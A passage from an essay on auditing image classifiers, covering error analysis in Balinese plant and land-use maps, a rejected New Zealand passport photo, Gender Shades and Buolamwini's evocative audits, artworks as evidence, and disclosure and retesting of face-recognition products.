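The Watson example is funny and illustrates the point well, but it needs a baseline. If Watson gives similar scores to nearly all formal prose, we learn little from the result about these two texts. Running a cookbook and a few private letters through the same system would show how much scores can differ.

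### Plants in forests and markets

*Machine Learning in Ethnobotany* (Böhlen and Sujarwo, 2020) describes more than 50,000 pictures, in 26 categories, of plants that people in Bali use for food, medicine or ritual. Local experts in three villages filmed the plants with mobile phones, and software used the soundtracks to label frames from the videos. The best of five networks, ResNet152, had an error rate of 21 percent on these plants, about the same as on ImageNet, which seems at first to show that a classifier can succeed in unfamiliar settings.

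In his 2021 paper, Böhlen says that the network was trained on bamboo, snake fruit and dragon fruit growing in forests, and that it could then recognize bamboo on construction sites and the fruits at markets. He gives this as an example of "unanticipated relationships", meaning results that suggest different categories or settings have something in common. This would be impressive if the network had never seen a market or a construction site.

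The earlier paper shows that the 2021 summary overstates what the network did. Pictures of markets and construction sites made up about 10 percent of the training pictures for dragon fruit, bamboo and snake fruit. With these included, the error rates were 2 percent for dragon fruit at a market, 8 percent for bamboo at a construction site and 38 percent for snake fruit at a market. Böhlen and Sujarwo write that error rates "increase markedly" without such pictures, but they don't give the higher rates.

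Even those three rates may be too high. Each was measured on 70 to 85 test pictures drawn from the source videos. The test pictures were not in the training set, but it is unclear from the paper whether other frames from the same videos were. If they were, a test picture could show the same pile of fruit as a training picture filmed a second earlier. An auditor should put all the frames of a video in either the training set or the test set and, to test recognition in new settings, leave every market picture out of training.

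The team came closer to testing an explanation in the case of cinnamon. It had too few examples from the first trip, and one of its networks, ResNext50, misclassified 26 percent of the cinnamon pictures. A local team member then filmed cinnamon plants at various stages of growth. Adding pictures from ten twelve-second videos cut the error rate to 5 percent. This supports the idea that the training pictures were inadequate, but it doesn't show whether the network needed more pictures or more varied ones. Adding an equal number of extra frames from the old videos would help to show which. The new cinnamon pictures also made results for lychee worse, so it is worth checking the other categories after a repair.

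Böhlen and Sujarwo blame the season for their results with mango and lychee. They collected pictures in February and March, but mangoes are in season from November to January and lychees mostly in December. This explanation is sensible, and another trip in December could test it.

### The rejected passport photograph

In 2016, passport software run by New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs classed an applicant's open eyes as closed. The applicant, Richard Lee, was a 22-year-old student who was born in Taiwan and grew up in New Zealand. The department blamed the lighting. Böhlen treats the case as slippage and writes that the software re-created "an ugly ethnic stereotype".

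*NZ government accused of racism* (2016), a news.com.au report, says that Lee tried several photographs and all of them failed. The passport office told him by phone that there were shadows in his eyes and uneven light on his face. He had new pictures taken at an Australian post office, and the software accepted one of them the same day. The repeated failures make a one-off glitch unlikely. Lee's eyes presumably hadn't changed between the pictures, so the later success suggests that lighting, or something else about the photographs, played a part.

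The error message is limited evidence of why the software rejected Lee's photograph. Rappler's *'Racist' robot rejects Asian-face passport photo* (2016) quotes a department spokesman as saying that the software interprets shadows on the face as closed eyes. The news.com.au report quotes the department as saying that closed eyes are the most common error, "and that was the generic error message sent in that case." On the second account, the message may not have described what the software found.

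Lighting and eye shape could also have worked together. Suppose the software measures how open the eyes are on a scale from 0 to 1 and rejects anything below 0.20. Suppose also that a shadow lowers the measurement by 0.06. Someone whose open eyes measure 0.35 will pass in either light, but someone whose eyes measure 0.24 will pass only in even light, because a shadow lowers the measurement to 0.18. The department could then be right that the lighting was poor, even though the software required better lighting from some people than from others. Designers of such software could have foreseen the problem. *State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) explains that pupils and irises should be fully visible in a passport portrait, but that eye size and shape vary with ethnicity and age, so the rule might need exceptions.

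To test this, an auditor could photograph East Asian and white volunteers with their eyes open, once in even light and once in uneven light, and submit all the pictures. If r is the share of photographs the software rejects, the quantity to check is:

(r East Asian, uneven − r white, uneven) − (r East Asian, even − r white, even)

A result clearly above zero would mean that poor lighting adds more rejections for East Asian applicants than for others. If the result is near zero but both differences are large, the software rejects East Asian applicants more often in any light.

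The department could learn a lot from its own records. It told reporters it handled about 25,000 online applications a month and rejected up to 20 percent of photographs submitted online. Even at one photograph per application, that could mean 5,000 rejections a month. The department said it did not believe its systems discriminated against specific individuals, but neither report gives rejection rates by ethnicity.

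More recent work shows that such comparisons are practical. In *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025), Kabbani, Raja and colleagues examined all the photo-quality measures in an international standard for differences by age, gender and skin tone. Most showed no clear bias, but two varied considerably with skin tone. The researchers did not compare results by ethnicity or eye shape, so their results cannot establish what happened to Lee.

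### Rice paddies on a sacred lake

Böhlen's later work in Bali uses classifiers that label each small patch of ground in satellite images, for example as "settlement" or "rice paddy". Together, the labels make a map. *Who Speaks for the Forest?* (Böhlen, Liu and Iryadi, 2022) describes maps of an area of central Bali that the Tamblingan, an indigenous community, claim as ancestral land and that the government has designated a state forest. The team works with the Wisnu foundation, a local organization that represents the community.

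One classifier labelled land near Lake Buyan as rice paddies, but a local expert confirmed that there were none there. The team thought this was probably because small patches of grassland and paddies reflect almost the same amounts of red, green and blue light, and only the infrared band helps to separate them. On a map made from a 2017 image, a cluster of supposed paddies and settlements turned out to be a cloud. The team also paid local residents to film places it was unsure about. One resident reported that some "open land" was temporarily a campsite, which nobody could have learned from the satellite image.

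The team scored each map with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The map that Böhlen and colleagues called the best for 2020 averaged 0.71 across the categories, but scored only 0.20 in its worst category. Another attempt averaged 0.72 and scored at least 0.69 in every category. They argue that a high average is necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't capture the different types of error, and that a map must also pass inspection by eye. This is reasonable, but they don't explain why they preferred the map with such a weak category.

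*Agroforestry in the Alas Mertajati of Bali, Indonesia* (Liu, Iryadi and Böhlen, 2023) comes closer to both explaining an error and testing the explanation. The classifier labeled parts of the shore of Lake Tamblingan as rice paddies. Local people have venerated the lake and a nearby temple since the 10th century, so they would find a map that showed commercial farming there particularly offensive. The team attributed the error to grasses that grow from the shore into shallow water and reflect light much as paddies do. The same error had appeared with an older type of satellite, so a quirk of the newer sensor is an unlikely cause.

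The team added training samples from around the lake and ran the classifier again. The false paddies shrank noticeably, although the average F1 for rice paddies fell from 0.80 to 0.77, while the score for agroforestry rose from 0.60 to 0.62. Because the team used the same satellite image and checked the same shoreline, the result shows only that the added samples helped there, not that the explanation was right. A better test would run the original classifier on other lakes. If the explanation is right, false paddies should appear where grass grows in shallow water and not along bare shores.

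The team let its local partners choose the final map and decide which errors mattered most. That makes sense when no map is accurate in every category, because a false paddy on a sacred lake lowers an F1 score as much as one in an ordinary field. However, the partners have a stake in a dispute with the government, which might suspect them of choosing the map that best suits their case. Publishing the scores of the rejected versions, as Liu and colleagues do, is a good safeguard. RealTechSupport's *On the Logics of Planetary Computing* describes an installation Böhlen built that lets visitors see how an analyst's choices affect the result.

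### A category that experts dispute

The clearest case of slippage in this work is agroforestry, which combines trees with crops and sometimes animals on the same plot. It matters to the Tamblingan as evidence that they use the land sustainably, but Indonesia's mapping agency has no official category for it. Liu and colleagues added one, but people could not always agree on where it applied. In January 2023 they visited plots with a local expert and reclassified several from agroforestry to mixed forest or mixed garden. Members of Wisnu and the research team later changed some of those labels again.

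Disagreement of this kind makes any accuracy score harder to interpret. If two experts agree on 80 of 100 plots, a classifier that matches the first expert perfectly will score 80 percent against the second. The best agroforestry score in that study, 0.62, may therefore partly reflect uncertainty about what counts as agroforestry. An auditor should have two experts label the same plots independently, and should report how often they agree alongside the classifier's score.

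A higher score doesn't remove the problem. Sughiarta, Kurnianingsih and colleagues (2024), in *GeoAI in resource-constrained environments*, compared three methods on the same area. A U-Net, a type of neural network, scored 0.82 on agroforestry, against 0.60 and 0.22 for the two older methods. Yet the team thinks the U-Net probably exaggerates how much agroforestry there is, because it processes the image in blocks 16 pixels (about 50 meters) wide, which are larger than some of the plots. If block size is the cause, the map should exaggerate the smallest plots most, and surveying a few dozen plots on foot would test this.

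The same team ran a large pretrained model, Satlas, on free satellite images of the area. It detected roads, water and buildings but no rice paddies or agroforestry. Sughiarta and colleagues suggest that Satlas was not trained on these categories and that the images were too coarse to show small plots. The first reason seems to conflict with their statement that the Satlas training data covers rice. Training a small classifier to find paddies in the same images would help test the second. If it succeeded, the images would contain enough detail, and the problem would be in Satlas.

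Clouds also caused an error in a project that uses AI models to describe mining sites. In *Scrapyard AI*, Böhlen and Krishna (2026) had an older general model, Llama 4 Maverick, write captions for satellite images and a second model grade them. One caption described scattered clouds as small mines, and the second model did not flag the error. Böhlen and Krishna call this "slippage", though it looks like an ordinary mistake, since the first model could have written "cloud". The grader's five criteria covered matters such as terminology, conciseness and attention to environmental conditions. None directly tested whether the caption was true, so it isn't surprising that the error got through. Comparing the caption with an image of the same site from another day would have exposed it, because the clouds would have moved.

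### From a cluster of errors to a test

An auditor can turn Böhlen's way of working into a procedure that starts by counting errors by category, source and predicted label. The auditor then needs to compare these counts with the makeup of the image set. If 60 percent of the errors are on canned goods, for example, those errors form a cluster only if canned goods make up much less than 60 percent of the pictures.

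Next, the auditor looks at the pictures, including the ones the classifier got right. If the correctly classified pictures also show large cans, size may have little to do with the errors. It helps to shuffle the pictures and have someone who doesn't know which ones were misclassified sort them by size, brightness and layout. People who know the place should look too, as the residents in Bali did, because they may recognize things the auditor would miss.

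This stage easily produces false leads, for the same reason that comparing many groups does. If twenty unrelated features each have a 5 percent chance of differing noticeably by accident, the chance of at least one false lead is about 64 percent.

The auditor therefore writes down what results to expect if the explanation is right, and what to expect if a rival explanation is right instead. If can size is the cause, the original network should do worse on large cans even in a bright store. If dim lighting is the cause, it should do badly on both sizes in a dim store and well on both in a bright one.

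Finally, the auditor tests the prediction on new pictures without retraining the network. In the supermarket experiment, the auditor could photograph 100 large and 100 small cans in a brightly lit fourth store, with a different product in each picture. If the network misclassified 40 of the large cans and 20 of the small ones, the difference would be 20 percentage points, give or take about 12. That would be good evidence that large cans are harder for this network to classify. If the error rates were about equal, the auditor could look for another explanation in the pictures, but would need a fifth store to test it.

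## Artworks and public demonstrations as audits

Error rates and follow-up tests mostly reach people already interested in classifiers. Some researchers and artists show a system's mistakes to a wider public through videos, exhibitions and interactive websites. These works can provide evidence about a classifier, but they usually support a narrower conclusion than audiences draw from them.

### Showing what an error costs

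Joy Buolamwini had the error rates of three commercial products from *Gender Shades*, but she came to think that error rates were not enough. Her MIT doctoral thesis, *Facing the Coded Gaze with Evocative Audits and Algorithmic Audits* (Buolamwini, 2022), gives two reasons: an audit doesn't necessarily get people with influence over a system to act, and its figures lack context, so they can establish discrimination without showing how it harms anyone. She therefore proposed the evocative audit, a work that shows how a system's failures affect people. Her adviser, Ethan Zuckerman (2021), explains in *hope and joy* that evocative audits complement statistical audits rather than replacing them.

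IBM's product misgendered about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades*. Each of them counts equally toward the error rate, whether she would have found the label humiliating or not minded it.

In Buolamwini's scheme, an evocative audit needs a counter-demo, which shows viewers a product failing. Companies, by contrast, introduce a product by showing it working on examples they have picked, as Steve Jobs did with the iPhone. In an early counter-demo, Buolamwini put on a white mask to get a face detector to find her face.

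In an excerpt that Literary Hub published from her 2023 book *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini describes how she made a longer work of this kind. Her intern, Deborah Raji, first ran the faces of actors from the film *Black Panther* through five companies' systems. IBM's system estimated that Angela Bassett, who was in her late fifties, was between 18 and 24. Colleagues smiled at the results, but the mistakes seemed remote from everyday life because the characters were superheroes.

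Buolamwini then chose women she admired, including Sojourner Truth, Ida B. Wells, Shirley Chisholm, Michelle Obama, Oprah Winfrey and Serena Williams. She searched online for widely used photographs of them, and Raji ran these through systems from IBM, Amazon, Microsoft and others. The results included "male" for Williams, "toupee" for a picture of Obama as a schoolgirl, and no face detected in one of a young Winfrey. Buolamwini drafted a script for an explanatory video, but a teaching assistant in a film class suggested a poem instead. She illustrated the poem by uploading photographs to the companies' public demo pages and recording her screen. Google's page returned "gentleman" for Truth, whose 1851 speech gave the poem its title.

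Joy Buolamwini asks in her poem *AI, Ain't I A Woman?* (2018), "Can machines ever see my queens as I view them?" She opened a talk at Stanford with it, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI 2019 Fall Conference* (2019), and the Algorithmic Justice League, which she founded, lists a live performance at Vision & Justice. Her thesis puts the combined reach of the poem and *Gender Shades* at more than a million people, but that figure doesn't measure what people concluded from the two works.

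The video shows that these products made these mistakes on these photographs, but it gives no error rate and doesn't compare Black women with white women. Some of the pictures may also have been hard to classify for reasons unrelated to skin color. Truth died in 1883, and the systems presumably learned mostly from modern photographs. Submitting portraits of white women from the same decades would show how much the age of the pictures mattered. *Gender Shades* compares the groups, so Buolamwini is right to present the two works as a pair.

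The harm to people is harder to judge. The label on Williams reminded Buolamwini of being asked as a child whether she was a boy or a girl, and "toupee" reminded her of the harsh chemicals used to straighten her hair. This is good evidence that such labels can hurt people who see them. But the pain in the poem is Buolamwini's, and a wrong label on a demo page probably did Williams and Obama no harm. To show how errors harm people when a system is in use, an artist would need someone whom such a system had turned away, such as Richard Lee with his passport photographs.

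### Four labels for any photograph

The artist Sebastian Schmieg makes the category list look strange. For *Decision Space* (2016), he invited visitors to The Photographers' Gallery's website to sort every picture on it into one of four categories: Problem, Solution, Past or Future. The gallery reports 29,032 clicks. Schmieg released the result as a dataset, *This is the Problem, the Solution, the Past and the Future* (2017), and used it for *Decisive Camera*, a website where people upload any picture and get a percentage for each category.

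A classifier might score a photograph of a bicycle as 41 percent "Solution". That score reflects how people labelled the training images, not a fact about the bicycle. A viewer can infer that training will produce scores for any list of categories, however odd, so a score is no evidence that a category makes sense. It does not follow that all lists are equally arbitrary, since people asked to sort the same photographs into "bicycle" and "no bicycle" would nearly always agree.

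Agreement of this kind is easy to measure. If two visitors sort the same pictures, and chance is the share on which they would agree by guessing, a common score is:

κ = (observed agreement − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

With four equally common categories, visitors would agree on 25 percent of pictures by chance, so agreement on 40 percent gives a chance-corrected score of only 0.2. With two equally common categories, they would agree on 50 percent by chance, and agreement on 95 percent gives a score of 0.9. Displaying both scores beside the work would help visitors tell a bad category list from a good one.

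### Face searches that always find someone

Jennifer Gradecki and Derek Curry's *Boogaloo Bias* (2021) exaggerates a police practice. Grba explains that American police who lack a good picture of a suspect sometimes search with an artist's sketch or a photograph of a celebrity lookalike. Gradecki and Curry trained a face-matching system on the cast of *Breakin' 2: Electric Boogaloo*, a 1984 film. They use it to "identify" members of the Boogaloo Bois, an anti-police militia that has little in common with the film but the name, in protest footage and live video. They tuned the system to return as many suspects as possible, whereas developers normally tune such systems to limit doubtful matches.

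A little arithmetic shows what that does. Suppose the system compares each passerby with 20 actors, and f is the chance that any one comparison gives a false match. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a passerby becomes a suspect is:

1 − (1 − f)²⁰

A crowd of 500 yields about 10 suspects when f is 0.1 percent, about 91 at 1 percent, and about 439 at 10 percent.

The work therefore supports the claim that a loose enough threshold will produce suspects even when there are none. It can't show that a police force uses such a threshold, or how often officers search with pictures of celebrities. The National Physical Laboratory's figures for five thresholds are much stronger evidence about policing, because they come from software used with a real police database. Gradecki and Curry could strengthen their evidence about policing by running the same footage at a threshold that a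 police force uses and showing the two counts side by side.

Rafael Lozano-Hemmer's *Level of Confidence* (2015) compares each visitor's face with those of 43 students who were kidnapped in Iguala, Mexico, in 2014 and most likely murdered. The screen always shows the student who looks most similar, with a score, though every visitor knows the match is wrong. Lozano-Hemmer used three algorithms that police and armies typically use to look for suspects, but all three are older than today's neural networks, so the scores don't show how current products perform.

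### A nudity filter that makes pictures

For the video *Machine Learning Porn* (2016), Jake Elwes used open_nsfw, Yahoo's network for detecting sexually explicit pictures, to generate new images. The results are abstract but look vaguely pornographic.

A filter normally takes in a picture and returns a score. One standard way to generate pictures with it is to start with random pixels and repeatedly adjust them slightly to raise the score. An auditor who has a classifier's weights can adjust pixels in a similar way to cause an error.

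Artists and researchers often add a second network that keeps the picture from turning into noise. This network also affects how the picture looks, so some of the fleshy curves may come from it rather than from the filter.

Pictures made this way can reveal colors and shapes that raise the score, and may show that a picture can score highly without containing a body. Grba reasonably connects the video with automated censorship online, but the video can't show how often a filter blocks harmless pictures, because its images were generated to score highly and nobody was trying to post them. To measure wrongful blocking, an auditor could submit 300 nude paintings from museum collections and count how many the filter would remove. If it removed 60, the rate would be 20 percent, give or take about 4.5 percentage points.

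The title may also partly explain why viewers see something pornographic in the video. Showing it to one group under its real title and to another as *Untitled* would reveal how many people see anything pornographic in it without the hint.

### Dataset pictures, averaged, blanked out and mailed

Bruno Moreschi, of the University of São Paulo, works with the image collections that developers use for training. His *Five experimentations in computer vision* (2023) describes a test of This Person Does Not Exist, a face generator trained on about 70,000 photographs from Flickr. Moreschi's colleague Lucas Nunes superimposed 100, 500 and 1,000 random faces from the generator. The three composites look almost identical, with seemingly white skin, dark eyes and brown hair, and Moreschi takes this as evidence of a lack of diversity.

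The composites' light skin suggests that lighter faces predominate. But the likeness between the composites is no evidence either way, because averages of large random samples from the same source always resemble each other. Every large average would come out near 0.6 whether half the faces had a skin brightness of 0.8 and half 0.4, or all had 0.6. Sorting a random 300 of the faces by skin tone and publishing the counts would directly test whether lighter faces predominate.

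Another experiment used Google's Open Images, a dataset in which boxes mark the labeled objects. Moreschi and Bernardo Fontes wrote a program that blanks out the boxes in nature photographs and leaves the scenery. Moreschi compares the boxes to the way colonial powers carved up territory from a distance. A viewer can't tell from the blanks what a classifier ignores, because a network trained on whole pictures also learns from the background, as camera-trap classifiers do when they connect a fallen tree with impala. The altered pictures would be a good test of this, since a classifier that still returns "deer" after the program has removed the deer is relying on the background.

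Moreschi also found an ImageNet folder of 1,252 pictures of people with fish they had just caught, and describes the people as invariably smiling white men. The folder's label is probably a kind of fish, since ImageNet's benchmark list has hardly any categories for people. A classifier trained on these pictures might treat pale hands as a sign of the fish. An auditor could test for this by submitting pictures of the same kind of fish underwater and in the hands of Black and Asian anglers.

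With the researcher Gabriel Pereira, Moreschi has also run pictures of artworks through commercial vision services. If a service labels an abstract sculpture "furniture", the result shows which of its available labels it applies to an object that its developers may never have considered. This is slippage in Böhlen's sense, but it is only weak evidence of how the service labels real chairs.

In the last experiment, which needs no software, Moreschi mailed dataset pictures as postcards, three at a time, to 85 researchers, artists and people who label images for pay. One recipient, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, got a picture of a sunset over a beach. It reminded him of a task in which he had to choose a beach's location from a short list, and "Acapulco" kept appearing among the options, probably because of a bug. One person's memory gives an auditor something specific to check, though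 it doesn't prove that a dataset contains too many images labeled "Acapulco".

Moreschi and Pereira turned the postcards into a classroom exercise and tried it with undergraduates in Brazil. The students asked where the pictures came from and what they left out. The trial didn't test whether the exercise made them better at finding a classifier's faults.

### Judging a work as evidence

A work's value as an audit depends most on whether it tests a system that people use. Buolamwini tested companies' own demo pages, which is close to testing the products. A classifier that an artist builds, like the one in ImageNet Roulette, can only show that a fault is possible.

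How the artist picked the inputs also matters. Suppose a vendor admits that its product is wrong on 1 percent of pictures. Someone who tries 100 pictures has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), so a single failure on screen is compatible with the vendor's claim. An artist who wants the failure to count as more than an illustration should state how many pictures they tried and what the results were for the rest.

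Random inputs can also work well in art. For *Random String of Emotions* (2018), Coralie Vogelaar used software to assemble portraits of herself from randomly chosen parts of facial expressions. An emotion-recognition program then gave each portrait percentages for happiness, anger, fear and so on. No feeling had produced any of these faces, so the percentages can't have measured one. The developer could fairly answer that the program only describes expressions, but that would be a much weaker claim than saying it recognizes emotions.

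Other people should be able to repeat a demonstration, which is difficult when the software keeps changing. The University of Bergen's database of art about machine vision lists 36 works related to hacking. The early ones target surveillance cameras, while many made since about 2010 try to fool the software. Adam Harvey's *CV Dazzle* (2010), a set of makeup and hair designs, blocked the most common face detector at the time. Harvey now warns that those designs don't work on current systems. Artists should publish the date, the software version and the original pictures, so that a later failure to reproduce the result can be evidence that the software has changed.

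Artists should disclose whatever they adjusted. In *All We'd Ever Need Is One Another* (2018), Adam Basanta set two scanners to scan each other and had a program compare the blurry results with artworks online, counting anything above 83 percent similarity as a match. One print was titled "85.81%_match: Amel Chamandy 'Your World without Paper,' 2009", and Chamandy began legal action over the use of her name and work. Because Basanta's threshold is known, anyone can see that 85.81 percent barely passes it and ask how many unrelated pictures would also pass. A gallery label with only the word "match" would be much more misleading.

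### What is known about audiences

There is little research on what people learn from these works. Hemment, Currie and colleagues held three online workshops in 2020 with the artists Jake Elwes, Anna Ridler and Caroline Sinders, along with engineers, social scientists and philosophers (*AI in the Public Eye*, 2023). The artists described several ways of making a system easier to understand. Ridler photographs thousands of tulips, labels them by hand and exhibits the whole training set, so that visitors can see the labor in it. Sinders builds systems together with the communities they might affect. Elwes adds pictures to an existing dataset to reveal who was missing from it.

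Ridler, Elwes and Sinders disagreed about how much a work should explain. Ridler leaves 10 to 20 percent of a work unexplained for viewers to puzzle out, and Elwes thought a purely explanatory work would bore nearly everybody. Sinders, who sees making AI systems understandable as part of her activism, was happy for art to explain things and even to be pedantic.

One engineer couldn't see how art would interact with her own work. Another worried that artists keep showing what engineers already accept, such as that data can be biased and take great effort to collect. Ridler had a good counterexample. She had carefully balanced a dataset, but her image generator still produced unbalanced pictures, and she hadn't seen the problem in the research literature. An observation like that could be useful to engineers if it came with counts of the pictures before and after training.

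Hemment and colleagues conclude that critical art about AI can help people learn through experience. Their evidence is what the artists intended and what the other participants expected, and all three artists are co-authors. The workshops didn't measure what audiences learned, and the paper notes that few systematic studies of audiences exist.

Researchers could run a simple study of this kind by asking viewers to guess how often the products fail on darker-skinned women before they watch *AI, Ain't I A Woman?*, just after, and a month later. The rates in *Gender Shades* were 21 to 35 percent, but someone who watches product after product fail on famous Black women may come away believing that the products fail on nearly all darker-skinned women. If the guesses rose from 2 percent to 30, the poem would have informed viewers, but if they rose to 90, viewers would have gone from underestimating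 the rate to overestimating it.

### Grba's objections

Grba says the best of these works raise awareness with "more panache and charm than investigative journalism", but thinks the field as a whole has serious weaknesses. One is that artists tend to substitute technical skill for thought. Software of this kind is hard to master, so an installation that works can feel like an achievement even if it conveys no idea. The objection is fair for some works, but it hardly applies to *Decisive Camera*, which is memorable because of its four words and which a stronger network would not improve.

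Grba also complains about unacknowledged borrowing. In *Keep Smiling* (2022), by Varvara Guljajeva and Mar Canet, visitors lose a fictional job when they fail to keep smiling for an AI interviewer. Guljajeva and Canet acknowledge *Cheese* (2003), in which Christian Moeller filmed six actresses holding a smile for up to 90 minutes, with an alarm that sounded whenever software rated them insufficiently happy. But they don't mention Carrie Sijia Wang's *An Interview with ALEX* (2020), which also puts visitors through a job interview with a fictional AI. Grba finds the resemblance striking and Wang's version better. He also points out that Schmieg was showing the absurdity of classification before ImageNet Roulette won praise for it.

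Two artists can easily arrive at the same joke about job interviews, so a resemblance doesn't prove copying. Repetition can even be useful in a work meant as evidence, because running an old test on a new product shows whether anything has changed, but only if the artist names the earlier test.

Grba's most serious objection is that these works rarely lead to lasting change. Academics praise them, the general public may find them aloof, and companies can use them to fix an embarrassing fault while carrying on as before. A philosopher in the Edinburgh workshops said that face recognition that works equally well on everyone could make the over-policing of minorities more efficient. In *Machine Vision and Tagging Aesthetics*, Bozzi (2023) cites the criticism that political art too often confuses making a problem visible with giving people power over it.

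Some works give people something to do. In 2020 Paolo Cirio prepared an exhibition of photographs of French police officers, cropped like the pictures in a face-recognition dataset. The interior minister condemned it and the show never opened, but Cirio used the attention to promote a petition against some uses of face recognition in Europe, which gathered about 50,000 signatures. He got them partly by exposing individual officers to the public, which is a lot of harm to risk for a petition. Giving people practical information is much less harmful. In an interview on PRINT's *Design Matters*, Buolamwini points out that people have the right to refuse face recognition at the airport but that most don't know it, and a counter-demo could end by telling them.

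It would also be unfair to expect one video to change an industry when few statistical audits do. Grba himself says that *Gender Shades* influenced American policymakers and AI companies, and he describes it as research that turned into an educational project "with artistic overtones". His example supports Buolamwini's case for combining the two kinds of audit more than it supports relying on art alone.

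He advises artists to find out who decides what a system is for, what its developers optimize and who benefits. He also advises them to be wary of sponsors, because the AI industry has paid for a good deal of AI art since the mid-2010s. Much of this information would fit on a gallery label. For a face-matching work, the label could name the company that made the software, the police force that bought it, the threshold in use and whoever paid for the exhibition.

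## Publishing the findings and checking what changes

An auditor who finds a fault has to report it in a way that lets the company check it and other people repeat the test. Another test is needed some months later to find out whether the company has fixed the fault. For example, Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested the three products from *Gender Shades* after the companies had updated them.

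### Records, notice and publication

During the test, the auditor saves each picture exactly as submitted, along with the full response, including every label and score, the date, the settings and the version of the service, if the company gives one. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, lets anyone confirm later that the file hasn't changed.

Auditors can tell the company what they found by following coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a practice from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately and gives the company time to confirm and fix it. After a set period, the finder publishes the flaw, even if the company has done nothing.

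In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini explain that *Gender Shades* followed similar steps. The tests took place in May 2017. On December 19, Microsoft, IBM and Face++ received the paper with the company names removed. They had 52 days to respond before *The New York Times* reported the results, with the names, on February 9, 2018. When Buolamwini presented the paper later that month, she also showed IBM's results for its updated product.

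In security, researchers report a flaw privately before publishing it so that criminals can't use it before the company fixes it. A high error rate for darker-skinned women gives criminals little to exploit, so a long delay would mostly benefit the company. A delay of a month or two is still worthwhile because the company may spot a mistake in the audit. The auditor can send the method, the error rates and a sample of the misclassified pictures, but should hold back the other pictures so that the company can't simply correct the classifier's answers for them.

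The published report should include the reference labels, the code and either the pictures or instructions for collecting similar ones. *Gender Shades* offered its pictures under license. IBM and Microsoft could not license them but got comparable results by following the paper's instructions, according to a letter from 26 researchers, reported in Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*.

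IBM's results were less comparable than the letter suggests. The company reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 percent. IBM counted only answers with a confidence score above 99 percent, while the researchers accepted whichever label scored higher. If a product gives no answer above that threshold for 71 of 271 women and gets 7 of the other 200 wrong, its error rate is 3.5 percent, but more than a quarter of the women have received no usable answer. An auditor should publish the error rate, the share of people without a usable answer, and the rule for turning scores into answers.

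Other people may find more faults after the audit ends. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) argues that policies built on periodic audits, such as New York City's law on hiring tools, lack a structured way to report these faults. HackerOne, a security company, has backed a similar call for outsiders to be able to report flaws in general AI models. Some companies might prefer to pay for reports, as Twitter did in a trial that invited people to look for bias. A report on such schemes, summarized by AIhub, recommends guaranteeing some public disclosure. Without that guarantee, a company could pay for a finding and keep it secret.

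### The second test

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on August 21, 2018, using the same portraits of members of parliament. They added Amazon's product and one from Kairos, a small face-recognition company. The error rates, in percent, were:

| Product | Darker women, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 0.5 |
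| Face++ | 34.5 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 1.6 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 17.0 | 12.1 | 4.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 | not tested | 6.6 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 | not tested | 8.7 |

All three named companies released new versions within about six months of receiving the paper. The new versions did much better on the same photographs, so the photographs had not been too poor to classify. In 2018 all five products tested still made the most errors on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men.

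IBM's improvement looks less impressive as a proportion. Its product misclassified about 94 darker-skinned women in 2017 and 46 in 2018, a fall of about half, while its errors on everyone else fell from about 60 to 10. Darker-skinned women so accounted for about 61 percent of IBM's errors before the update and 82 percent after it. An auditor comparing two dates should report the counts as well as the change in percentage points.

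The rates also leave out any face that a product failed to find. For IBM, Kairos and Amazon, the published rates match whole numbers of errors among 271 darker-skinned women. Microsoft's exact rate, 1.52 percent, instead matches four errors among 263 or 264, so its product probably failed to find seven or eight of the women. Counting those as failures would raise its rate to about 4 percent, still far below 20.8 percent.

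### Whether publicity caused the improvement

The audit probably had some effect. IBM and Microsoft mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which greatly reduced the errors it had publicized. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors pressures each to keep up. Microsoft and Face++ released their new versions one day apart, which fits this idea but could be a coincidence.

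The audit may have influenced how IBM tested and announced its new model, but it probably didn't start the project. In February 2018 Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson, said the company had been working on the model for eight or nine months, which puts the start around May or June 2017, roughly half a year before IBM received the paper. IBM had chosen to address Buolamwini's questions directly, but Puri said the model "isn't specifically a response to her paper", according to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*.

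Amazon and Kairos seem to provide a comparison, since the first audit had not named them and their error rates were higher. But the effect of naming a company is a difference between two changes:

effect = (named before − named after) − (unnamed before − unnamed after)

Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so we don't know how much their error rates changed afterward. Amazon's later error rate for darker-skinned women was about 31 percent. If it had been 50 percent in 2017, it would have fallen by about 19 percentage points, roughly as much as Microsoft's, even though nobody had named Amazon. It could also have been 31 percent in 2017 and not changed at all. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't tell how fast the unnamed products were improving.

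The unnamed companies had also heard about the problem. The founder of Kairos responded publicly to *Gender Shades*, and Buolamwini wrote to Amazon in June 2018. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reports that she also emailed its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, that summer. Kairos updated its system in October and Amazon in November, before the second audit named them in January 2019. Those updates could be ordinary maintenance or a delayed effect of the first audit.

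A stronger design would test ten companies, pick five at random to name, and test all ten again six months later. Chance alone would make all five named companies improve more than every unnamed one only once in 252 times. The auditor would have to keep quiet about five faulty products for those six months, which is hard to defend if people are being turned away or arrested because of them. Keeping quiet would be more acceptable for products with little effect on anyone's life.

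### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, who ran Amazon's AI services for business customers, replied in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. He complained that Raji and Buolamwini had tested an outdated version and had not disclosed their confidence threshold. He also said that Amazon could not reproduce their results and that they had not responded to its offers to collaborate.

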